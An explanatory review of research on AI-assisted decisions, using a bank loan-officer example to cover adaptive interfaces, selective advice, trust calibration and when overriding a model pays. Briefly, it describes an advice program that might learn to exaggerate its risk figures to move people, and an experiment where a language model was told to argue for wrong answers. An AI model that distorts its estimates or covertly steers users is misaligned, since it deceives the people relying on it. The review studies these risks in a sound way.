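Someone who judges similar cases well will probably judge this one well too. But an officer may have decided only a few dozen applications with known outcomes, and hardly any will resemble the one in front of her. Ma and colleagues got around this by working out the rules a person seems to follow, then applying those rules to a large set of old cases. Their participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The method has four steps:

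1. **Collect decisions.** The person judges 20 cases without the AI.
2. **Infer rules.** Software fits a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to the 20 answers and turns it into if-then rules. One rule might be "if married and working more than 45 hours a week, predict a high income".
3. **Correct the rules.** The person adds, deletes or edits rules. A button shows how many of their own earlier answers conflict with each rule.
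4. **Estimate.** For each new case, the software finds the ten most similar old cases, uses the rules to predict what the person would have answered, and compares those answers with the truth.

The researchers chose rules after a preliminary study in which ten people edited the decision tree itself. Seven said the tree did not represent how they had decided. One explained that he sometimes started from age and sometimes from education.

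The fourth step uses this formula:

correctness likelihood = average over the N similar cases of [w × correct + (1 − w) × 0.5]

w = 2 / (2 + distance)

*Correct* is 1 if the rules give the right answer on the old case and 0 if they don't. *Distance* measures how much the old case differs from the new one. An identical case has a weight of 1. As the distance grows, the weight falls towards 0 and the case's contribution moves towards 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

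Suppose the software finds four old applications similar to the one the officer is looking at:

| Distance | Weight (w) | Officer's rules | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | right | 0.625 |

The average is 0.66. If the model's confidence is 0.60, the officer is more likely to be right, so she should decide first. If its confidence is 0.68, the model is more likely to be right.

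For unusual applications, the formula biases its estimate of the officer's accuracy towards 0.5. An officer whose rules were right on all ten old applications, each at a distance of 6, would get an estimate of only 0.625. Nothing pulls the model's confidence towards 0.5 in the same way, so the comparison tends to favour the model on applications unlike any the bank has seen, where its confidence may be least reliable.

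The estimate also leaves out what people know that isn't in the data. If the officer knows that the applicant's employer has just closed, her rules can't include this, because the old files have no entry for it. The method can detect that she uses the recorded facts better than the model does on some kinds of application, but not that she has information the model lacks, which is often the best reason to ask her.

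### How good are the estimates?

To test the method, Ma and colleagues had 30 people judge another 20 cases alone. The automatically inferred rules predicted 77.5% of their answers, and the edited rules predicted 80.7%. The difference was not significant, so a bank might reasonably decide not to have its officers edit the rules.

The estimates correlated with people's actual accuracy (r = 0.482), but the researchers seem to have compared each person's average estimate with that person's overall accuracy. If so, the correlation is evidence that the method can identify which people are better at the task, but it doesn't show whether the method can identify which cases a particular person is better at.

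A more relevant test used only the cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. The method correctly picked between them in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for a rule of trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% and the person otherwise.

Even a user who always followed the interface would gain little from this improvement. In the main experiment, which used the same 20 cases, the AI was right on 14. Unaided people were right on about 80% of those 14 and about half of the other six. So for a typical person, there were only about six cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Choosing the right side ten percentage points more often on those six cases adds 0.6 of a correct decision, which raises accuracy across all 20 by three percentage points.

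### Three ways to use the estimate

Ma and colleagues built three interfaces around the comparison:

- **Direct Display.** Two gauges show the person's and the AI's correctness likelihood beside the AI's recommendation, and a sentence says which of the two is probably more likely to be right.
- **Adaptive Workflow.** If the person's likelihood is higher, they answer first and then see the recommendation. If the AI's is higher, they see the recommendation immediately.
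- **Adaptive Recommendation.** People always see an explanation of the AI's prediction, but they see the recommendation itself only if the AI's likelihood is higher.

Adaptive Workflow anchors people to the AI's recommendation when the AI is more likely to be right, and to their own answer when they are more likely to be right.

The experiment had 289 valid participants, with 56 to 59 in each group. All of them judged 20 cases alone and edited their rules before judging 20 more. One group got no help with the second 20 cases. Another saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and the last column of the table compares each design with this group.

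| | Right decisions | p-value against AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% | – |
| People alone | 72.1% | – |
| Recommendation with AI confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Direct Display | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Adaptive Workflow | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Adaptive Recommendation | 75.4% | 0.078 |

Only Adaptive Workflow beat the AI's confidence at the usual threshold of 0.05. Ma and colleagues conclude that all three designs achieved complementary performance, but they report no statistical test against people alone, who did slightly better than the AI. A rough t-test on the published averages and spreads gives p-values of about 0.015 for Adaptive Workflow, 0.04 for Direct Display and 0.06 for Adaptive Recommendation. If we correct for making three comparisons, only Adaptive Workflow would pass, and narrowly. So the evidence for complementary performance is fairly good for that design and weak for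 the other two.

It is also unclear how much the estimate of the person's ability contributed. Unlike the confidence display, the three designs use that estimate, but they also do more to make people act on it. No group was asked to answer first whenever the AI's confidence was below 70%, which would need no model of the person. By the same rough arithmetic as before, people who followed the AI when its confidence was above 70% and their own judgment when it was below would have got about 76% right, as many as with the new designs. People who saw the confidence got 72%, because they didn't follow any such rule. Much of the gain may therefore have come from steering people more firmly rather than from estimating their ability.

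### Which cases improved?

The designs helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who used them agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only its confidence. The evidence for this was clear for the two adaptive designs and marginal for Direct Display (p = 0.07). When the AI was right, the researchers found no significant differences.

The next table divides the 20 cases by the AI's confidence and correctness, and again compares each design with showing the AI's confidence.

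| The AI was | Cases | Direct Display | Adaptive Workflow | Adaptive Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident and wrong | 2 | better | better | marginally better |
| unsure and wrong | 4 | no clear difference | marginally better | better |
| unsure but right | 6 | no clear difference | no clear difference | worse |
| confident and right | 8 | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

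The first row is the most promising because it covers confidently wrong recommendations, which a confidence score can't expose. But every participant judged the same 20 cases, so the result depends on two people's incomes and might have been different with another pair.

Adaptive Recommendation hid the AI's advice when the person's estimated likelihood of being right was higher than the AI's. This protected people from the AI's mistakes but also hid its correct answers. When the AI was right in these cases, people made fewer right decisions than with either of the other designs.

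Hiding the recommendation on some cases seems to have also affected how people used it on cases where it was visible. Ma and colleagues suggest that people who often saw no recommendation became sceptical of the AI and got used to deciding without it, so they may have used its advice less when it did appear. A designer who hides advice on some cases therefore has to check how people use it on the rest.

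### What people made of it

Participants found Direct Display and Adaptive Workflow more complex than the plain confidence display. Ratings of mental demand, trust, satisfaction, autonomy and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly. Participants found the estimate of their own ability more acceptable with Adaptive Workflow than with Direct Display, which showed it as a number.

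Participants' comments help explain why Direct Display didn't do better. About a third said they followed whichever side had the higher figure, as intended. A quarter ignored the figures, and 23% doubted that anyone could estimate their ability so easily. Some looked at the gauges only when they disagreed with the AI (15%) or felt unsure (10%), a sensible way to save effort. With Adaptive Workflow, 53% said answering first made them think harder about the task, while 46% said the changing order had little influence because they treated the AI as a second opinion anyway.

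Ma and colleagues recommend explaining more clearly where the estimate comes from, and say a bank should confirm that the estimate is reliable before using it. They also recommend that the system update its model of each person as they learn. The system could use its prediction of the person's answer as well as the likelihood that the answer is right. If the person and the AI will probably agree and neither is likely to be right, the interface could argue against their shared answer instead of confirming it. Adaptive Workflow badly needs a safeguard like this, since the AI's agreement can make people more confident in a shared mistake.

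They also accept that a better interface can help only to a limited extent when the person and the AI know nearly the same things. They call their gain of three to four percentage points unremarkable and suggest training AI systems to be strong where people are weak. The method is limited to tasks that people can describe in if-then rules, which work for five facts about a person's job but not for a chest scan. The researchers also don't know whether the method could model an expert.

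### Letting the system decide some cases itself

All three designs leave every final decision to the person. With *learning to defer*, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples. As in the three designs, the system compares how likely the person and the AI are to be right. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should hand over a case whenever the person is more likely to be right.

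In the imaginary loan test, a system that sent the self-employed applicants to officers and decided the others itself would get 84 of 100 decisions right, as many as the rational decision-maker. Officers would have fewer files to read and couldn't over-rely on the model where it decides alone. But nobody would check the decisions the model makes alone, and many organisations want a person to be accountable for every decision.

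The simplest version passes every case where the AI's confidence is low to a person. People still need help with these cases, but they are the ones where the AI's advice is most doubtful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts on which an AI's confidence was 62% or less. Help that stated the AI's judgement was the most useful when the judgement was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the evidence and search results raised accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden judgement was right, and did not hurt accuracy where it was wrong.

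*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar test with 122 cases where the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on only 46 of them, so it made sense to hand them to people. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where its first choice was right. Where its first choice was wrong, the increase was five points and not significant. Both experiments suggest that a system handing an uncertain case to a person should provide evidence or a shortlist, without its own verdict.

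Sorting cases by confidence fails if confidence doesn't indicate who is right when the person and the AI disagree. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, using the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and the team's did little better than chance. Teams could also mute an AI to stop it from answering certain questions for them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, but 73% of their muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost them points. Unlike loan officers, these players saw immediately whether each answer was right.

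### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A system that waits for the person's answer doesn't have to predict it. Noti and Chen (2022) tested this approach in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Their 1,096 participants each judged 50 defendants, estimating from 0% to 100% the risk that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. After each estimate, a separate program, the "advising policy", decided whether to show the participant an algorithm's estimate. The researchers had trained this policy on 6,250 earlier estimates to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person.

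The policy chose correctly 74% of the time and showed advice on 37% of estimates. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so large errors lower it much more than small ones. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. In the last two columns, an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Harmless defendants rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
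|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice led to slightly but significantly better scores than constant advice. It also changed which mistakes people made. About 33 of every 100 defendants in the data violated their terms. Compared with constant advice, selective advice would lead people to wrongly label about ten fewer of those 100 as high-risk, but to miss about three more violators. A better score doesn't mean a court would accept that tradeoff. In every group, people judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. The gap was slightly smaller with selective advice than with constant advice, but larger than with no advice.

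The last row is an upper limit because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. It is well above the other rows, so a more accurate policy could still improve decisions a great deal.

People followed the algorithm's advice more when they saw it less often. They adopted its exact figure 31% of the time when they always saw it, 74% when a learned policy decided when to show it, and 68% when it appeared at random. Rarity itself therefore seems to make advice more persuasive, whatever its quality. Within the random group, people who saw less advice also followed it more. People may thus be especially likely to accept a wrong recommendation from a system that shows advice selectively.

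Constant advice also almost stopped people from estimating a risk of zero, which the algorithm never did. Without advice, people gave zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. With selective advice, they continued to give zero estimates. When people copy the AI's style of judgement, their own judgement becomes less useful as a second opinion.

### Learning which kind of support works

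An interface can do more than show or hide the AI's advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes software that chose between four options: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. Participants chose which of two exercise programmes was better for a fictional person. The researchers first gave 142 people these options at random. From the results, the software learned which option had led to the most right answers in each of 64 situations, defined by factors such as the topic, the person's earlier answers and their need for cognition.

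In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who got help chosen to improve their accuracy made more correct decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone.

But the facts that defined each situation included whether the AI was right. The software mostly learned to offer help when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. No real system could do this reliably, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Their result is best read as an upper limit. It is surprisingly low, since people would have got about 88% right if they had accepted every correct recommendation and judged the remaining cases as well as they usually did.

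The experiments also measured overreliance, which Gajos and Mamykina's work on learning could not do because their AI was always right. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also overrelied more. Showing an explanation without the recommendation, as Adaptive Recommendation does, therefore doesn't guarantee that people will resist a wrong answer. An optional button doesn't suit everyone either, since people with a low need for cognition clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

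Bhatt and colleagues' system, Modiste, starts with no data about a person and learns as they work. It offers some form of support, checks whether the person gets the case right, and gradually favours whatever has led to the fewest errors on similar cases. It therefore doesn't need to estimate who is more likely to be right. An officer who is less accurate than the model but always ignores its advice gains nothing from seeing it, and Modiste would also learn this from the officer's results.

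In tests with 80 people, Modiste's results depended on how much the best form of support varied from case to case. For an image task, the researchers blurred or altered different pictures for different sources of help, so that no single source was always best. People made significantly fewer errors with one version of Modiste than with any fixed form of support, although each group had only five people. On exam questions, most people did better with a language model's answers than without them, and Modiste was no better than always showing those answers.

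Modiste also requires immediate feedback on whether each decision was right. A bank waits years to learn whether a loan goes bad, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The bank could train such a system on old applications with known outcomes, but its loan officers and the economy may have changed since.

### Telling people, or steering them without saying so

Showing an officer that she is probably wrong makes the system's assumptions visible, but it can also do harm. Five participants in Direct Display said that low figures made them doubt their ability. If the estimate is mistaken, the officer may abandon a correct answer and still be accountable for the result. The estimate is also sensitive because a manager could use it to judge her performance, even though it may rest on only 20 practice decisions.

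Ma and colleagues suggest using the estimate to set the order of the screens instead of showing it as a percentage, partly because an exact percentage looks more certain than it is. Participants accepted the estimate more readily in that form. But this design, called Adaptive Workflow, shows the AI's recommendation first so that people will lean towards it, and people who don't know this can't correct for it or object. If participants accepted the steering because they hadn't noticed it, their acceptance does little to justify it.

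It seems better to explain the rule and leave out the personal score. The screen might display, "You decide first on applications from self-employed people, because officers have been right about them more often than the model." The officer can then question the rule, and a button could let her see the recommendation early. None of these experiments compared telling people about the adaptation with hiding it, so some of the benefit might disappear once people know.

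Hiding a recommendation is harder to justify than delaying it. Suppose the model predicts with 60% confidence that an applicant will default, but the interface hides this prediction because it estimates that the loan officer is 66% likely to be right. If the loan fails, the bank will have withheld a warning from the person responsible for the decision. Adaptive Workflow avoids this problem because people eventually see every recommendation, and its accuracy was at least as high as when recommendations were hidden.

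*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that gives advice only if one of its rules covers the case and it predicts that the person is at least 50% likely to accept the advice. This reduces the time people waste on advice they reject. But an officer who is stubbornly wrong about one type of applicant would never see the advice that contradicts her, and because she would accept most of the advice she did see, she and the model would seem to rarely disagree.

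Noti and Chen's system guards against manipulation by separating the risk algorithm, which is trained only to be accurate, from the advising policy, which decides only whether to show the algorithm's estimate. A single program trained to improve people's final answers might learn to exaggerate, for example by stating a risk of 60% when its actual estimate is 45%, because people usually move only part of the way towards advice.

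Adaptation can also leave the estimate of a person's skill out of date. If an officer sees the model's answer first on the kinds of applications where she once seemed weak, the bank no longer sees her unaided decisions on them and can't tell whether she has improved. A new officer would also get less practice at deciding alone on the applications where she most needs it. The bank can avoid this by asking every officer to decide before seeing the model's answer on a small random share of all applications, regardless of the officer's estimated skill.

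## How does trust in the system as a whole affect decisions on single cases?

A loan officer who works with a model for months forms an opinion of it. She may have heard in training that it is 90% accurate, and she may remember the week when it approved two applicants who soon defaulted. On a busy day, this opinion may determine how carefully she reads the next file. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people often use such a general impression instead of examining each recommendation. But even if her impression is accurate, she can't use it to decide which recommendations to override, because it is the same for every file.

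### Stated and observed accuracy

A model's *stated accuracy* is the figure its developers report, usually from a test on data they did not use for training. Its *observed accuracy* is how often people see it give the right answer in use. The two may differ, for example when the bank's current applicants are unlike those in the test.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach studied how both figures affect reliance. Participants read descriptions of 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. For each date, they gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. After 20 dates, they saw how many they and the model had each got right.

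In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions from a model. The researchers told some of them that its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave the others no figure. In the first half, people who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Everyone then saw that the model had been right 80% of the time. In the second half, the difference was smaller but still significant. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching rates before this feedback and 1.4% after it. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer had no detectable effect.

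Two more experiments varied the observed accuracy. When the model had been right every time, people still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%, but this difference disappeared when it had been right 55% of the time. In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, the model's accuracy in the first half was 55%, 80% or 100%, but everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. People switched more often if they had seen the model do well, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

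People's opinion of the model therefore changed how they treated identical recommendations. But these results show only how often people followed the model, not whether they got better at choosing when to follow it. A higher stated accuracy may make people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect.

A confidence score, unlike an accuracy figure, changes from case to case, so it might counteract a person's general opinion of a model. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied people who had both kinds of information. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence, especially once they had seen how it performed. An officer who thinks highly of a model may therefore pay too little attention to a low confidence score.

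### Visible errors

A system's failures affect people's trust more than its successes do. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues that found this among people looking for faulty products with an automated system's help, although their trust still settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than people did. An officer who sees the model miss an obvious fraud in her first week may start overriding it on applications that don't involve fraud.

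Catching other people's errors may also do little to raise trust in a system. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI tool then corrected the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. People trusted the adviser less after an error, but they did not trust the AI more when it caught the error.

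### Five conversations with an assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to rely on a good assistant and ignore a bad one. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

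The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record: it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Both versions agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

The third of the four experiments is the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly chose who received it. For each participant's fifth conversation, they picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant then argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. The table shows how many people it persuaded, out of about 200 who had conversations.

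| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied far more on the assistant that had been right. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded slightly more people than the consistently right one, but the difference was not significant. Their decisions showed no sign that they had learned how good the assistant was.

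Every switch in this table was a mistake, because participants had started with the right answer. RSR was only 33% among people who knew that the assistant had been right four times, compared with 79% among those who knew that it had been wrong four times. Feedback protected people from a bad assistant, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to a good assistant's error. They were right to think better of the good assistant, but that opinion led them to the wrong answer in this case.

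This result doesn't show that feedback does more harm than good, because the researchers arranged for the trusted assistant to fail on the fifth question. An assistant that is usually right would normally deserve the extra trust. The danger is greatest when the next case differs from the ones people have seen the system get right. For example, an officer who has watched the model do well on 50 salaried applicants may trust it too much on her first self-employed applicant.

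In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their own answer to the fifth question, and the assistant's answer could be right or wrong. With feedback, 95% of people followed the assistant that had always been right, and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Most people who had seen the assistant fail four times therefore still followed it when they were unsure of their own answer, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

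People sometimes resisted a false argument without becoming more sceptical of the assistant. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had been hearing false arguments were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

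The fourth experiment compared the language model with other participants acting as advisers. In the first conversation, when people knew nothing about their adviser's record, the model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it and the human advisers persuaded 50%. After the model had given four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

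Another possibility is that the model's arguments were persuasive from the start, whatever people thought of the model. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. Across all conditions, these messages persuaded 17% of people in the final round, while conversations persuaded 42%. Either way, a designer can't assume that new users will be cautious until a system has proved reliable.

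Real assistants rarely argue for wrong answers on purpose, and most of the participants were students who earned nothing extra for being right. A loan officer who is accountable for her decisions might check more. But checking may not tell her whether the recommendation was right, which would leave her in the same position as the people without feedback.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Because a bank sees outcomes only for the loans it approves, and only after years, its officers may get a distorted impression of the model. Suppose that out of 100 applications, the model approves 8 people who will default and refuses 12 who would have repaid. If officers follow every recommendation, they will find out about the 8 defaults but none of the 12 mistaken refusals. They may conclude that the model is too lenient and start refusing more people, although its more common mistake is to refuse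 good applicants.

In 2021 Lu and Yin found that people who get no feedback on outcomes judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is sensible if their confidence is justified. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. An officer who is sure of a mistaken rule of thumb will think well of a model that makes the same error.

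When people are usually right, an adviser's agreement with them can still help them judge the adviser. Jones and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, apparently by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by making each assistant agree with participants half the time and choosing questions that participants had answered wrongly half the time. Their experiments may therefore underestimate what experienced officers could learn without feedback.

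A bank that can't provide prompt outcomes for new loans could let officers practise on old ones. They would decide, see the recommendation and then learn what happened. Reporting the results by type of application would probably help. In the imaginary loan test, officers who saw only the overall result would learn to follow the model whenever they disagreed with it, even about self-employed applicants, where the officers were usually right. None of these experiments tested feedback by type of case.

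### People's opinion of their own ability

An officer's opinion of the model matters less than how well she thinks it performs compared with her. In Yin and colleagues' study, people seemed to trust the model more after the feedback screen if its score was higher than their own. But a model that has done much worse than its stated accuracy may lose people's trust even if it is still better than they are.

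Someone who overrates her own ability might therefore reject advice she needs. The *Dunning-Kruger effect* is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether this effect influenced how 249 people relied on AI advice when answering multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each of six questions alone, then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of them. They then estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

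| Estimate of own score | Right final answers | Switched after disagreeing | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores followed the AI less and did worse. He et al. conclude that overestimating oneself leads to underreliance. But underreliance could also make people count as overestimating themselves, because they were estimating their scores on the answers they gave after seeing the advice. Suppose two people each expect to get four answers right. One ignores the AI's good advice and gets two, while the other follows it and gets five. The first counts as having overestimated herself and the second as having underestimated herself, even though they were equally confident. Measuring overconfidence on one set of questions and reliance on another would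 be a better test.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, although they were more confident and more accurate. People who enjoy demanding mental work were somewhat harder to persuade.

He et al. also tested a tutorial. After the first six questions, some participants worked through four more and saw the right answers, with an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four. Participants then answered another six questions with the AI. The table covers the 87 people who misjudged their score on the first six questions and then took the tutorial.

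| | Right final answers | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate too high (50 people) | 46% → 51% | 24% → 36% | 29% → 52% |
| First estimate too low (37 people) | 73% → 55% | 68% → 45% | 72% → 30% |

After the tutorial, both groups estimated their scores more accurately. The people who had overestimated themselves also relied on the AI more appropriately, although these gains did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Those who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse at this. He and colleagues suggest that this group learned they were better than they had thought, saw the AI make mistakes, and began to feel superior to it. Average trust ratings barely changed.

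Luck may explain much of this. People who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to score closer to average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. The two groups finished with similar accuracy, close to the 57% average for all participants. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier results, not with similar people who had skipped the tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference.

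Chance alone doesn't easily explain why the people who had underestimated themselves ended with a lower RSR than the other group. But each person saw only two wrong recommendations per set of six, so these figures are very imprecise. A tutorial written to humble overconfident people could plausibly harm others, but this experiment does not establish that.

### Teaching people where the AI fails

A person's *mental model* of an AI is their understanding of what it can and can't do. For decisions on single cases, the most useful part of that understanding is knowing the AI's *error boundary*, which separates the cases the AI gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

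The same amount of scepticism about a model can help or harm, depending on which cases it affects. Suppose loan officers follow the model on every application in the loan test and get 80 right. A trainer then shows them several of the model's errors, and they become more sceptical in general. If they now keep their own answer in 14 of their 34 disagreements with the model, chosen at random, they will get about 76 right. If a trainer instead teaches them that the model is weak on self-employed applicants, and they keep their own answer in the 14 disagreements about those applicants, they will get 84 right.

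In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) used a debugging exercise to try to teach people about an AI's errors. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind its answer. Before or between these decisions, some participants practised on eight other reviews. They corrected the AI's highlighting, said whether its answer was right, and then saw how they had done.

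The exercise made people rely on the AI less, but did not help them estimate its accuracy or rely on it more appropriately. The researchers think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people too low an opinion of it. The exercise also misrepresented the AI, which was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others. The researchers had chosen at random which practice verdicts were wrong, so the reviews with wrong verdicts may not have shared any feature that people could look for later.

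Training seems to work better when it concerns a kind of case people can recognise. In one study by Chiang and Yin, described by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, people who were taught in a short lesson that a model may do worse on data unlike the data it learned from then relied on it less when they met such data. This is evidence that a lesson can affect decisions on particular cases. In a second study by Chiang and Yin, also described by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, a lesson on how machine learning works reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but made no difference to the rest. Perhaps people have to know a task fairly well before they can apply a general lesson about AI to it.

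Another approach is to teach people the task itself. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that people need the knowledge to check an AI's advice as well as an understanding of its strengths and weaknesses. In their experiment, 100 people classified images with an AI that explained its advice with example images, some from the category it had chosen and some similar ones from another category. These examples helped people learn the task, and those who learned more were better at keeping their own right answers when the AI was wrong. People also became better at accepting its correct advice, but only if they had learned enough.

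The researchers could control who saw examples but not who learned from them, so people who learned quickly may already have been better at judging advice. Even so, there is good reason to expect this kind of learning to help with single cases, because an officer who has learned to read a self-employed applicant's accounts can check the model's income figure in a given file, whatever she thinks of the model. Schemmer and colleagues also raise the risk that people who have learned a little may decide they no longer need the AI's advice.

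## When do case-level and system-level calibration call for different designs?

Lessons about a model's mistakes can help loan officers judge single recommendations but can also make them think less of a model that is usually right, as seems to have happened in the debugging exercise. Conversely, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who knew that an assistant had always been right were more easily misled when it argued for a wrong answer.

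A designer may therefore have to choose between case-level and system-level calibration. Counterarguments and warnings encourage people to question each recommendation, but may push their overall trust below what the system deserves. Accuracy figures and a visible record of success can raise trust to the right level, but people may then review each case less carefully. Which problem is worse depends on how much people's overrides improve on the AI's recommendations.

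### When does overriding the AI pay?

The simplest alternative to judging each recommendation is to follow all of them. Compared with that policy, people gain a right decision whenever they keep their own right answer against wrong advice. They lose one whenever they keep their own wrong answer against correct advice. The difference is:

change in right decisions = (RSR × cases where only the person is right) − ((1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI is right)

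Overriding helps only if the result is positive. Like the loan test, this break-even rule assumes that people give either their own answer or the AI's, so only cases where the two differ matter.

For interface B in that test, the rule gives (9/12 × 12) − (8/22 × 22) = 1, a gain of one right decision.

Now suppose the bank buys a model that is 95% accurate. The officers are still right on 70 of 100 applications, but there are only 4 where they are right and the model is wrong, and 29 where the model is right and they are wrong. If they behave as before, they gain 3 correct decisions compared with the model alone and lose about 10.5, a net loss of about 7.5. The table also includes interface A, whose users accept more of the model's advice, both good and bad.

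| Right decisions out of 100 | 80%-accurate model | 95%-accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the model | 80 | 95 |
| Interface A | 79 | 90.7 |
| Interface B | 81 | 87.5 |

Interface B is better with the old model and worse with the new one, although its users are just as good at telling right advice from wrong. Real officers would probably come to trust the better model more, which would reduce the loss.

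The rule also shows how good people's judgement has to be. To beat the old model, officers must be more than 1.8 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one (22 ÷ 12). Officers using B are 2.1 times as likely. To beat the new model, they would have to be more than 7 times as likely, so even if they kept every right answer of their own, they would need to accept over 86% of the model's correct advice.

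Designing for case-level judgement makes sense when a model is only slightly better than the officers and they make different mistakes. When the model is far better, an interface that encourages doubt about every recommendation will probably do harm. The bank should then help officers trust the model and ask for close scrutiny only where it has evidence that officers can improve the decision.

That evidence may concern a type of case. With the old model, the bank could ask officers to judge self-employed applicants independently, where they did better than the model, and encourage them to follow the model on the rest. Officers wouldn't need to distrust the model in general.

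### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every mistake equally. With the 95%-accurate model, officers using B prevent 3 errors and introduce about 10.5, so their overrides are worthwhile only if a prevented error would have cost more than 3.5 times as much as an introduced one. For example, if the prevented errors are defaults that would cost $10,000 each, and the introduced errors turn away good customers worth $2,000 each, the bank saves $30,000 and loses about $21,000.

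It also assumes that the bank is free to follow the model every time. Where the law or the bank's policy requires a person to make the decision, an officer who approves whatever the model recommends may satisfy the requirement only formally. If officers have to exercise their own judgement, interface B should be compared with officers working alone. By that standard it is a success even with the new model, since it raises their accuracy from 70% to 87.5%.

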